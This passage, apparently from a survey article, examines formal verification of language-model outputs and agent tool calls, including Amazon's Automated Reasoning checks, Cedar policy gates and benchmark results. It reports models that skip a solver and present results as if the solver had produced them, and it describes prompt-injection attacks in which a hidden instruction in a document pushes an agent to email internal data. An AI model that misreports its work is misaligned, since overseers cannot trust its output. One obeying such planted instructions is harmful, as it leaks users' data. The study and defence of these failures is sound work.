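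Some language models skip the solver and report results as if it had produced them. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the rate ranged from 15.3% for a GPT model to 52.5% for a Qwen model. Excluding invalid inputs lowers the Qwen rate to 28.6%. The surrounding software can prevent this by running the solver itself and reading the result directly.

### Controlling which facts a model can add

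*CPUNeSy* describes a barrier against one of these failures, in which the model supplies the conclusion as a premise. The designer lists the symbols the model may use for facts from the source and leaves out every symbol that a rule should derive. In the library example, the model could supply due dates and reservations but not Renewable(Emma), which could come only from the renewal rule. This works whatever the model outputs, because the barrier rejects the forbidden symbols. In the main experiments, however, the restriction was an instruction in the prompt, and the researchers tested an actual barrier only afterwards, on recorded outputs.

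The barrier does not stop the model from adding "not Reserved(Emma)", because reservations are on the permitted list. Catching that requires a source check, which tests whether the text supports each fact. In experiments on ContractNLI, where the task is to decide whether a contract supports a statement, a language model did this check. The system first translated each case twice and kept only answers on which both translations agreed. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers remained after this step, and the source check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With a model called Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, so there it is worthwhile only if giving a wrong answer is at least 1.75 times as bad as losing a correct one. Neither repeated translation nor a source check by a language model reliably catches a misreading that all the model calls share.

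### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability and triviality tests | Rules that contradict one another or rule nothing out | Consistent rules with the wrong meaning |
| Translation back into language | Missing exceptions, wrong scope and added facts, if a reader compares the texts | Errors that a fluent paraphrase hides |
| Tests generated from the rules | Wrong results in concrete cases | Conditions for which the rules have no symbol |
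| Equivalence checks between candidates | Any difference in meaning between two translations | Errors that all the translations share |
| Expert review | Every kind of error, including missing vocabulary | Whatever the expert overlooks |

Satisfiability tests take little computation, but they show very little about whether a formula has the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a system to translate technical requirements into temporal logic, rewarding formulas that were neither contradictory nor trivial. The system's outputs passed both tests 86% of the time, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference, so at least 58% passed with a different meaning. Some references may be faulty, as in the collections that Saha and colleagues audited, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

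*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* checks for contradictory premises by replacing the conclusion with "False" and running the prover again. If this proof succeeds, the premises contradict each other and can prove anything, so the original proof doesn't support its conclusion.

Translating a formula back into language lets people who cannot read logic review it. Quansah and Bonnah use fixed phrases for this, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", which preserve the formula's meaning exactly. Their system can also use a language model to write a smoother explanation. People who rated these explanations found them fluent and accurate, but the ratings do not show whether a reader would spot a wrong formula. Fixed phrases are clumsy, but they avoid the risk that a language model may accidentally correct an error in the explanation and so hide it from the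 reader. For example, if the formula for a library's renewal rule omits the exception for reserved books, the model might add "unless someone has reserved the book" because libraries usually have such a rule.

With generated tests, a solver produces a concrete case and a person judges whether the rules give the right result. Suppose the library's renewal rule omits the exception for reserved books, but the symbol Reserved still exists. The solver can generate the case "the loan is due on Friday, today is Wednesday, and another member has reserved the book", and a librarian will see that the renewal should not go through. If the symbol Reserved is also missing, no generated case can include a reservation, and the librarian will probably accept every one.

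Saha and colleagues used such a test on the driving code. For each section, the system produced one of the shortest sequences of events that broke the formula, and members of the team judged whether it also broke the law. It did in 89 of 106 sections, or 84%. Every correct formula passes this test, but some incorrect ones do too. For example, a formula that covers only one of a law's three prohibitions passes because everything it forbids is illegal.

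An equivalence check tests whether two candidate translations, R₁ and R₂, mean the same thing. The solver searches for a situation that satisfies R₁ but not R₂, then for one that satisfies R₂ but not R₁. If neither exists, the translations are equivalent. For example, if the first version of a library's renewal rule has an exception for reserved books and the second doesn't, the solver finds a reserved book that a member can renew only under the second.

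NEUROSTAR uses disagreements between translations to improve them. Language models write four candidate translations, a program finds sequences of events on which they disagree, and a language model decides which sequences fit the English text. The candidates are then revised. On two collections without ambiguous requirements, Saha and colleagues reached 96.4% and 100%, compared with 93.4% and 97.4% for ordinary prompting. If all four candidates contain the same mistake, the procedure accepts it. Amazon's commercial service also relies on repeated translation.

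*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares translations of EU regulation by different language models and finds that they can disagree substantially. The comparison locates the passages where the translations diverge but doesn't show which reading is correct, so an expert has to decide. This is a sensible division of labour because the expert can concentrate on the disputed passages.

### A conditional guarantee

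A sound solver cannot make up for an unreliable translator. If the policy and the user's premises are correct and the checker approves only entailed claims, every wrong approval requires a translation error, so

P(wrong approval) ≤ P(translation error).

A sound solver does not make translation errors less likely. The probability of at least one error grows with the number of claims in an answer. If a system mistranslates 2% of claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten claims has about an 18% chance of containing an error. Many of these errors will lead the solver to reject the answer or leave it undecided rather than wrongly approve it, but how many can only be known by measuring.

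Defenders of formal translation usually reply that it at least makes errors visible. Lahiri argues that users can inspect the formal program, property and assumptions, find what the system modelled wrongly and correct it. His results give this some support, because he could trace most of the wrong verdicts to incorrect assumptions about the permitted inputs. A language model that judges an answer directly leaves no comparable record of how it interpreted the policy.

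This reply is much stronger for rules than for claims. A librarian can spend an afternoon reviewing the renewal rule, and every later answer benefits. Nobody reviews the translation of each chatbot answer before the member reads it, so only an automatic check can catch a misread "it" or an added "not Reserved(Emma)" in time. A log of the formulas would let the library find the mistake later, perhaps after a complaint, but the member would already have relied on the answer.

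## A measured test on policy answers: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks combine two of the remedies for translation errors. Experts can review the translated policy before anyone relies on it, and software compares several translations of each answer before giving a verdict. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and measure how often it approves wrong answers to questions about written policies. All but one of them work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that sells the checks.

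### Building and vetting the policy model

The service first turns a written policy into a policy model made up of variables and rules. Each variable has a type, such as yes/no or a number, and a description in English. A language model reads the document one passage at a time and writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers. If a rule is malformed, the system sends it back to the language model for repair.

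The system then merges the passages into one policy model. It combines variables with similar descriptions, so "admission fee" on one page and "entry price" on another can become a single variable. The system can easily make mistakes at this step, because "fee before tax" and "fee after tax" also have similar descriptions but must stay separate.

The rule language supports arithmetic, fixed lists of categories, and the connectives "and", "or" and "not", but not the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". An and colleagues consider this sufficient because companies write their policies for ordinary readers. However, the language could not express a shop's rule that no item may be refunded twice. It also allows rules that multiply unknown numbers together, so a solver may never reach an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that such arithmetic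 can cause timeouts.

Experts can vet the policy model in several ways. A program reports unused variables and contradictory rules. For reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB, the system uses fixed templates to put each rule into English. Experts can also write test questions with expected verdicts or have the solver generate test cases. A generated case needs no translation, so an unexpected result means the policy model is wrong. With a written question, the fault may be in either the policy model or the translation.

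AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores the policy model for coverage and accuracy. It calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translating answers correctly. For example, the description of a variable for months of employment should state that "2 years" is translated as 24.

Reviewing a long policy takes a lot of work. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes per rule, an expert would need about 49 hours to read the rules once.

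### Three translations and seven verdicts

When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and claims, using the policy model's variables. For instance, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the claim that the visitor can enter.

An SMT solver then compares the translations. Each translated statement gets a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that imply it. Suppose two models translate the sentence above correctly and the third drops the premise and says only that the visitor can enter. The third version implies the first two, so the correct statement scores 3/3. But the first two do not imply the third, so the version without the premise scores 1/3. By default a statement needs 3/3, so the service reports an ambiguous translation.

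The verdicts are easiest to explain with the park policy that An and colleagues use as their example:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee in credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells credits in fives.
- The discount is at most 25% for visitors who use credits.
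- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The service has seven verdicts. The examples in the table apply the park policy, and the last column gives the action that AWS recommends.

| Verdict | Condition | Example | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim | "The low-season fee before discounts is $37.50" | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The rules and premises refute the claim | "The low-season fee before discounts is $40" | Rewrite or block the answer |
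| Satisfiable | The rules and premises leave the claim open | "No, $35.40 is not enough" | Add the missing condition, ask the user, or send the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | The visitor says that the low-season fee before discounts is $45 | Look for a contradiction in the question, then in the policy model |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | "You can pay half of it with those" | Ask the user, or improve the variable descriptions |
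| NoTranslations | The variables cannot express the text | "The café opens at nine" | Add variables if the subject matters |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of linked claims | Shorten the text or simplify the policy model |

An answer with several claims can receive several verdicts. The service ranks these from an ambiguous translation (worst) to Valid (best) and uses the worst as the overall result, so one doubtful claim is enough to prevent approval.

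A Valid verdict covers only the claims that the service translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim Valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the customer's software has to check for that warning. The service returns findings but never blocks an answer, so the guarantee also depends on the customer's software withholding answers that were not found Valid.

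### The senior with $35.40

A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot says it is not. The table shows the cost with and without credits.

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| Fee with the $10 processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part of the fee paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
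| Price of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. Buying 15 credits shrinks the discount, but the credits cost $9 and cover $15 of admission, so the visitor gets in with six cents left. No other purchase works, because 10 credits bring the total to $37.54 and 20 would cover more than half of the fee.

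All three translations agreed on the premises (a senior, low season, $35.40) and the claim (entry is not allowed). The solver found one situation where the claim is true (no credits) and one where it is false (15 credits), so the service returned a verdict of Satisfiable, with both situations as feedback. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, judged the same reply correct. Both calculated a price of $35.75 and dismissed credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating the total with credits.

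The reply "No" is false, because the visitor asked whether there is a way to get in, and there is. The Satisfiable verdict is too mild. The rule language cannot express "there is some number of credits that makes entry possible", so the policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor. A plain "Yes" would get the same verdict, although it is correct. To be approved, the chatbot would have to say "Yes, if you buy 15 credits".

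### The main experiment

An and colleagues tested the system on a modified version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. Suppose a document grants a benefit to residents over 60. "Yes, if you are over 60" is correct, "Yes" leaves out a necessary condition, and "No, if you are over 60" contradicts the document. The team created wrong answers by altering correct ones in ways like these.

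The resulting set had 563 examples, 377 of them with correct answers. The other 186 answers should not pass: 112 contradicted the document, 56 lacked a condition, four combined contradictory conditions, and 14 responded to questions that the document does not answer. Each system judged every example three times, because language models can give different results on repeated runs. Each system therefore made 1,689 decisions, 558 of them on answers that should not pass. Nobody vetted the policy models for this experiment.

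| Method | Measured soundness | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 14 | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language-model judge, all three votes agree | 98.2% | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Language-model judge, one vote | 97.9% | 35 | 92.0% | 35.4% |
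| Language-model judge, one vote with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 118 | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 1 | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 33 | 86.4% | 18.6% |

Precision is the share of approvals that are correct. The single-vote judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about a year old, so newer models might do better. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several sampled responses. LINC and Logic-LM have a language model translate the text into logic for a solver, but they translate the background knowledge again for every question.

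Amazon's checks made far fewer wrong approvals than the judges, but they also approved far fewer answers. If the judge with three votes had withheld two thirds of its approvals at random, it would have made the same number of wrong approvals as Amazon's checks (10), but only 122 correct ones to Amazon's 169. This favors the formal method, but with so few wrong approvals the difference could be due to chance.

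Part of the caution may also come from the extracted rules rather than the solver. In a related test with 1,566 decisions, An and colleagues gave the three-vote judge the rules instead of the source document. Its wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and its recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

These results come from the company that built the product, and the modified data set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, lists the paper in its *Accepted Papers* among industrial experience reports and case studies. The reviewers' acceptance lends the work some credibility but does not replace an independent test. An and colleagues also acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice. For example, a chatbot may invent a plausible condition, and the experiment has no category for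 that.

### What 99% soundness means

The measured soundness of 99.4% means that 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. Only 179 of those decisions were approvals, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. A checker that approves nothing scores 100% on this measure, and one that approves everything scores 67%, because a third of the test answers were wrong. A program that approved a random 3% of answers would make about 17 wrong approvals and score 99.0%.

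The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 99% of its answers are correct, a checker that approves everything has a measured soundness of 99%. That meets Amazon's target, although the checker has caught no errors.

The first version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) treated soundness above 99% as a sign that the false positive rate was close to zero. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker approves, which would be 100% in the last example. The later version reports the two figures separately, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

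An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of exchanges a day and want to know how likely any one exchange is to end in a wrong approval. They concede that the measure rewards abstention, so they pair it with recall. But a user who has just received an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and precision is the right measure for that. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* reports the verification results of a related system as precision and coverage, which show both how reliable approvals are and how often users get one.

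The soundness measure also counts a crash as a decision without a wrong approval, which raises the scores of systems that crash often. Logic-LM failed to produce a verdict in 1,149 of the 1,689 cases and LINC in 696, compared with five for Amazon's checks. Logic-LM's 33 wrong approvals give it a soundness of 98.0% over all the cases, but 93.9% over the 540 it completed.

The repeated runs make the evidence look larger than it is. A system can wrongly approve the same example up to three times, so Amazon's 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four examples.

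### How much redundancy helps

Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals by 63%, from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals by 47%, from 317 to 169. Precision therefore rose only from 92.2% to 94.4%, and most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

Redundancy would have worked far better if the three translators' errors were independent. With one translation, the system approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.8%. Three independent systems with that error rate would all approve the same wrong answer about 0.01% of the time (0.048³). For 558 wrong answers, the expected number of wrong approvals would be 0.06, but there were 10 in the experiment.

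One likely reason is that all three translations share a policy model. If that model lacks an exception, a wrong answer that ignores the exception will be approved even if all three translations are perfect. Comparing translations cannot reveal a fault in the rules, so it may have been unable to catch some of the 27 errors.

The translators may also misread the same sentences in the same way. AWS says the models translate independently, but this means only that each one works on its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a test of 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.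 A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These were multiple-choice tests, so the figures do not apply directly to translation into logic.

A third possibility is that some of the test labels are wrong. Removing a condition from an answer does not make the answer incorrect if the question already states that the condition holds. The test would then count an approval as an error even though the service was right. The published counts do not separate these causes. Separating them would require examining the approvals counted as errors one by one, or repeating the experiment with vetted policy models.

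Requiring only two of the three translations to agree raised recall by two percentage points, to 16.9%, far below the 28.0% for a single translation. The way the service combines findings may explain this. According to AWS, any translation below the threshold adds an ambiguity finding, and the worst finding determines the overall result, so one differing translation can prevent approval even when the other two agree.

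### Vetting an airline's refund policy

To measure the effect of vetting, An and colleagues built two policy models of Ryanair's refund policy, one straight from the language model and one that people had corrected. They tested both on 62 statements and answers taken from the policy, a language model and three people. Of the 62, 44 were correct.

| Policy model | Correct approvals (of 44) | Wrong approvals (of 18) |
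|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 |
| With vetting | 20 | 0 |

Vetting raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. The absence of wrong approvals is less impressive, because there were only 18 chances to make one. If the vetted system wrongly approved 15% of incorrect answers, it would still get through 18 of them without an error about 5% of the time. The fall from two wrong approvals to none could easily be chance. (The paper gives the false positive rate before vetting as 8.7%, but two out of 18 is 11.1%.)

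The improvement in recall may also be somewhat overstated, because the reviewers ran some of the tests while correcting the policy model. Only about a third of the tests were new to the model.

The vetting took several hours and exposed ambiguities in the policy that the airline, not a solver, would have to resolve. Passengers may get a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but it's unclear whether this includes those who took the flight anyway. The policy is also unclear about deaths that occur on the day of travel rather than before it. A language model that translates the policy will adopt one reading without flagging the ambiguity.

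Other problems came from the translation. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists the exceptions much later. The language model turned both passages into strict rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

If the airline denies a passenger boarding on a flight that operates, the passenger meets both conditions, so one rule requires a refund and the other forbids it. The service returned the verdict Impossible and named the two rules. Checking whether the whole rule set can be satisfied would miss this conflict, because the rules agree about every other passenger.

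### Revising rejected answers

A chatbot can use the service's feedback to correct its answer. In the park example, the two situations show that the result depends on credits, so the chatbot could change "No" to "Yes, if you buy 15 credits". When An and colleagues tested this kind of revision on answers about six businesses' vetted policies, the service approved 9% of them at first and 46% after three rounds.

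How often revision succeeded depended on the first verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones became Valid, but only 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones did. This makes sense because rewriting an answer can add a missing condition but can't repair contradictory rules or supply a missing variable.

Revision raised approvals much less with the main benchmark's unvetted policy models, from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and to 23.6% after ten.

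In both tests, the service itself decided which revised answers were valid, so a rise in approvals does not prove a rise in correct answers. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to be approved. If each version of a wrong answer had a 1.8% chance of approval, an answer that stayed wrong through the first check and three revisions would have a 7% chance of being approved at some point. Revision can also make an answer easier to approve by removing content. For example, "You can enter if the park allows you to enter" follows from any set of rules. The service attaches a warning to claims that are true whatever the policy requires, but an answer can be vague without meeting that condition.

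Two language-model judges also assessed the benchmark answers after ten rounds. They rejected about 43% and 26% of the answers that Amazon's checks had approved. These rejections are weak evidence that the approved answers were wrong, because judges of the same two kinds had rejected 68% and 29% of the correct answers in the main experiment.

The 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable provide better evidence. After revision, Amazon's checks approved an answer to one of them. A three-vote language-model judge approved answers to nine when it directed the revision, and three other methods approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but on these questions Amazon's more cautious system was clearly better at withholding approval as a chatbot revised its answers.

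### Whether low recall is worth its cost

An and colleagues defend the 14.9% recall by arguing that low recall leads to "more deferrals, not more failures". They say an incorrect approval causes real harm in a regulated industry, while withholding approval only delays the answer, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the case to a member of staff.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the price of a deferral. Suppose that staff handle every unapproved answer at a cost of one unit each and make no mistakes, and that every wrong approval costs c units. The total costs for the 1,689 decisions in the main experiment are then:

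- Staff handle everything: 1,689
- LINC: 1,613 + c
- Amazon's checks: 1,510 + 10c
- Language-model judge with extended thinking: 1,018 + 49c

Amazon's checks are better than the judge only if one wrong approval is worse than about 13 deferrals. If it is worse than about 18, sending every answer to staff is better than using the checks, because about one in 18 of their approvals is wrong. LINC would be better than Amazon's checks above about 11 deferrals, although that result rests on a single wrong approval. So the argument that wrong approvals are extremely bad does not by itself favour Amazon's system.

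The limits change if the chatbot's answers are correct more often than those in the test set. If 95% are correct and the error rates stay the same, Amazon's checks do better than the judge when a wrong approval is more than about 110 times as bad as a deferral, and better than sending everything to staff when it is less than about 160 times as bad. A wrong promise of a large refund could fall in that range, but a wrong park ticket price probably would not.

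Automatic revision makes deferrals less burdensome, but it adds time and expense. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so the four checks for an answer revised three times take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time to write each new version. AWS also charges for every check, whatever the verdict. On the six vetted policies, 54% of the answers still had no approval after three rounds.

The defence is more convincing for a company whose staff already review every answer. With an unvetted policy model, the checks would spare them from reviewing about a tenth of the answers. With a vetted model, the checks might spare them nearly half, but the only evidence on how many wrong answers would then go undetected is the 18 from the airline test.

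## Checks in commercial and operational use

Amazon first offered its Automated Reasoning checks as a preview in December 2024. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised a verifiable proof that an answer is accurate, but gave no accuracy figure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the general release in August 2025, advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

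Read literally, AWS's figure is the share of correct responses that the service detects. This is recall, which was 14.9% in the experiment by An and colleagues. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) explain the figure differently in *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups, writing that when the service flagged an answer as Valid, the flag was correct in over 99% of cases. That would be precision, which was 94.4% in the published experiment. Measured soundness did exceed 99%, but it also counts every answer the service withheld. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the claim to unambiguous translations, but the experiment's approvals already met that condition because all three translations had to agree. Precision might be higher with a vetted policy model.

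In June 2026 Amazon added two workflows for automatic policy refinement, which AWS describes in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). In one, the customer writes test questions with expected verdicts, and the system works out which changes would make the policy model pass them. In the other, the system rewrites variable descriptions and types that lead to ambiguous translations. The customer approves every change before it takes effect.

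Refinement should save editing work, but a policy model can pass every test and still be wrong. If a shop's tests cover late returns and faulty goods but not gift cards, the rule for gift cards can stay wrong, or a repair elsewhere can break it. Holding back some tests until refinement is finished would catch some of these errors. The announcement gives no figures for refinement's effect on accuracy. Refinement also can't settle what an unclear policy means. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, names both formalization and getting people to agree on rules as major challenges.

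Amazon also argues that the service costs less than human review. Buliani and colleagues assume that a reviewer costs $40 an hour and handles 50 chatbot exchanges an hour, so reviewing 100,000 exchanges a month costs $80,000. They estimate that the service would check the same exchanges for $13.60. The comparison holds only if the checks replace the reviewers. If staff still reviewed every answer that the service did not approve, the monthly cost would be about $71,500 at the approval rate in the main experiment, and about $43,200 at the rate for the six vetted policies after three rounds of revision.

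### Checking an action instead of an answer

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a program that issues refunds. Each tool call is structured data containing the tool's name and arguments of fixed types. Rules can refer to those arguments directly, so the checker doesn't have to translate the agent's prose, although someone still has to translate the written policy into rules.

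Amazon sells such a check, called Policy, as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that tests each request before the tool runs. The gateway can block a call, whereas the answer checks only return findings. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Cedar has no loops, so every check finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input.

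One of Amazon's example rules, from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, permits the user "refund-agent" to process refunds under $500. Another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. A call is allowed only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

Suppose that on 1 October a customer asks for $180 back on a coffee machine ordered on 1 June:

1. The agent calls the refund tool with an amount of 180 and an order date of 1 June.
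2. The gateway reads the username "refund-agent" from a signed login token.
3. The first rule permits the call, because 180 is less than 500.
4. The second rule forbids it, because 122 days have passed, so the gateway blocks the refund.

Suppose the agent misreads the order and enters 1 August as its date. Only 61 days seem to have passed, so the refund goes through. AWS writes that the rule will deny any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date, but this is true only if the agent supplies the correct date.

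The other facts are safer. The agent can't alter the signed token, and today's date comes from the system clock. The agent chooses the amount, but the tool pays out whatever amount the call contains, so no single refund can reach $500 even if the agent gets the sum wrong. The order date lacks this protection because it only describes a past event. The shop could fix this by having its own software look up the date in its database. The rules also don't cover some relevant facts, such as whether the customer has returned the machine or already received a refund.

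Some systems for checking actions still have the translation problem. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code in advance, but in its experiments a language model fills in the arguments that the code checks.

Cedar also helps people maintain rules, because a solver can compare two versions of a rule set. In one of AWS's examples, a shop excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, and an editor then narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction. The solver reports that the new version is more permissive, and a person has to decide whether the shop intended the change.

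### Rules about several calls

Cedar checks each request separately, so an agent could issue five refunds of $400 without breaking the $500 limit. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how such rules can fail when an agent makes several requests at once. For example, a rule that caps total transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers would allow three simultaneous requests for $2,000 each, because none has completed yet. The rule would block the third if it added up requests instead.

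Cedar's solver-based analysis cannot be used on rule sets that contain these conditions, so an editor no longer gets a warning like the one about discounts. The checks may also slow down as the record of calls grows, and they are worthless if someone can forge that record.

Other rules depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that summarises a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to email internal data to an attacker. The paper's system, FORGE, records which events may have influenced which others and applies Datalog rules to this record. One rule blocks any external email that depends on both untrusted input and a sensitive file. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the policy expresses what the user wants and that the recorded facts are accurate.

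### Tests on customer-service agents

Researchers often test such rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Some tasks require the agent to change a record correctly, and others require it to refuse (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Violation rates need to be read together with task success, because an agent can avoid breaking rules about tool calls by never calling a tool.

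In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system from their company, Corners, that uses a language model to turn a policy into rules and then applies those rules without a language model. The agent was a 26-billion-parameter model. The table counts calls that would change the database. The compliant calls are the total minus the violations.

| Policy | Rule violations without the gate | Rule violations with the gate | Compliant calls, without and with |
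|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 119 and 113 |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 423 and 542 |

In the airline tasks, the gate removed almost all the violations and hardly reduced the number of compliant calls. The size of the improvement depends partly on how strictly one reads the rule that customers must confirm changes. Without the gate, 36.8% of the airline calls broke a rule under a more lenient reading.

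The effect on task success was smaller. The gate did not significantly raise the airline agent's success rate on a single attempt, but it raised the chance that two, three or four attempts at the same task would all succeed. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, success improved significantly even on single attempts, although compliant calls fell from 54 to 26. Success can rise while compliant calls fall because refusing is the right result in some tasks.

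The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own claims. This deals with errors like the wrong order date, but it can block legitimate work. In simulated banking tasks with planted malicious instructions, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. The gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be chance.

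The rules needed a lot of repair before they were usable. From "authenticate the user before any action", the language model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Simple checks for such defects repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalizing the same two policies took a few hours each, and that auditing the results later revealed wrong and missing rules. In real use, this work would have to be repeated whenever a policy or a tool changed.

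Yu and colleagues also summarise results from other teams. FORGE raised task success from 58% to 98%, but on only six selected airline and retail tasks. Four hand-written gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model read the conversation before each call that changes data. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this system, it increased average running time by 74%, while their own gate decides in microseconds.

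### Rules in a prompt

The agents in the NOMOS test had the policy in their instructions from the start, but most of the airline agent's calls still broke it. *VERAFI*, a system for answering questions about company accounts, relies on this weaker arrangement. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's tools to turn accounting standards into more than 80 formal rules, including one that defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. They put rules into the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4. Although the system's full name includes the word "Verified", no solver tested the answers.

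In *VERAFI*, the model reads the rule and may or may not follow it. A separate checker would extract the figures from an answer, calculate the ratio and reject the answer if it was wrong. The paper says that the prompt contains both the formal rules and their English versions, but the prompt printed in the paper includes only the English versions.

A language-model judge rated factual correctness at 90.4% without the rules and 94.7% with them. The test probably had only about 21 questions, since all the recall scores for document retrieval are multiples of 1/21. At that size, the gain of 4.3 percentage points is smaller than the change one answer would make. The result is therefore weak evidence about rules in prompts and no evidence about symbolic checking of answers.

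### Reports on damaged medical devices

Sigloch and Benzmüller's *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) tests HAIMEDA, a system outside Amazon that does include a separate checker. HAIMEDA helps an expert witness in Germany write damage reports on medical devices. It runs on local hardware because the expert may not send case files to outside services.

Before the language model writes a section, a logical check tests whether the expert has supplied enough information. For a section describing damage, the input must contain the device's category, plus either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage. SHACL, the standard for validating graph data, can also express such either-or requirements. Either check can confirm that a serial number is present, but not that it belongs to the damaged device.

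After the model writes the section, HAIMEDA uses fixed patterns to check its dates, numbers and identifiers against the source. It accepts 03.11.2024 as another form of 2024-11-03, but flags BF-1HTJO where the source has BF-1HTJ0, because the last character should be a zero. To compare whole sentences, it uses a learned similarity measure, which is not symbolic.

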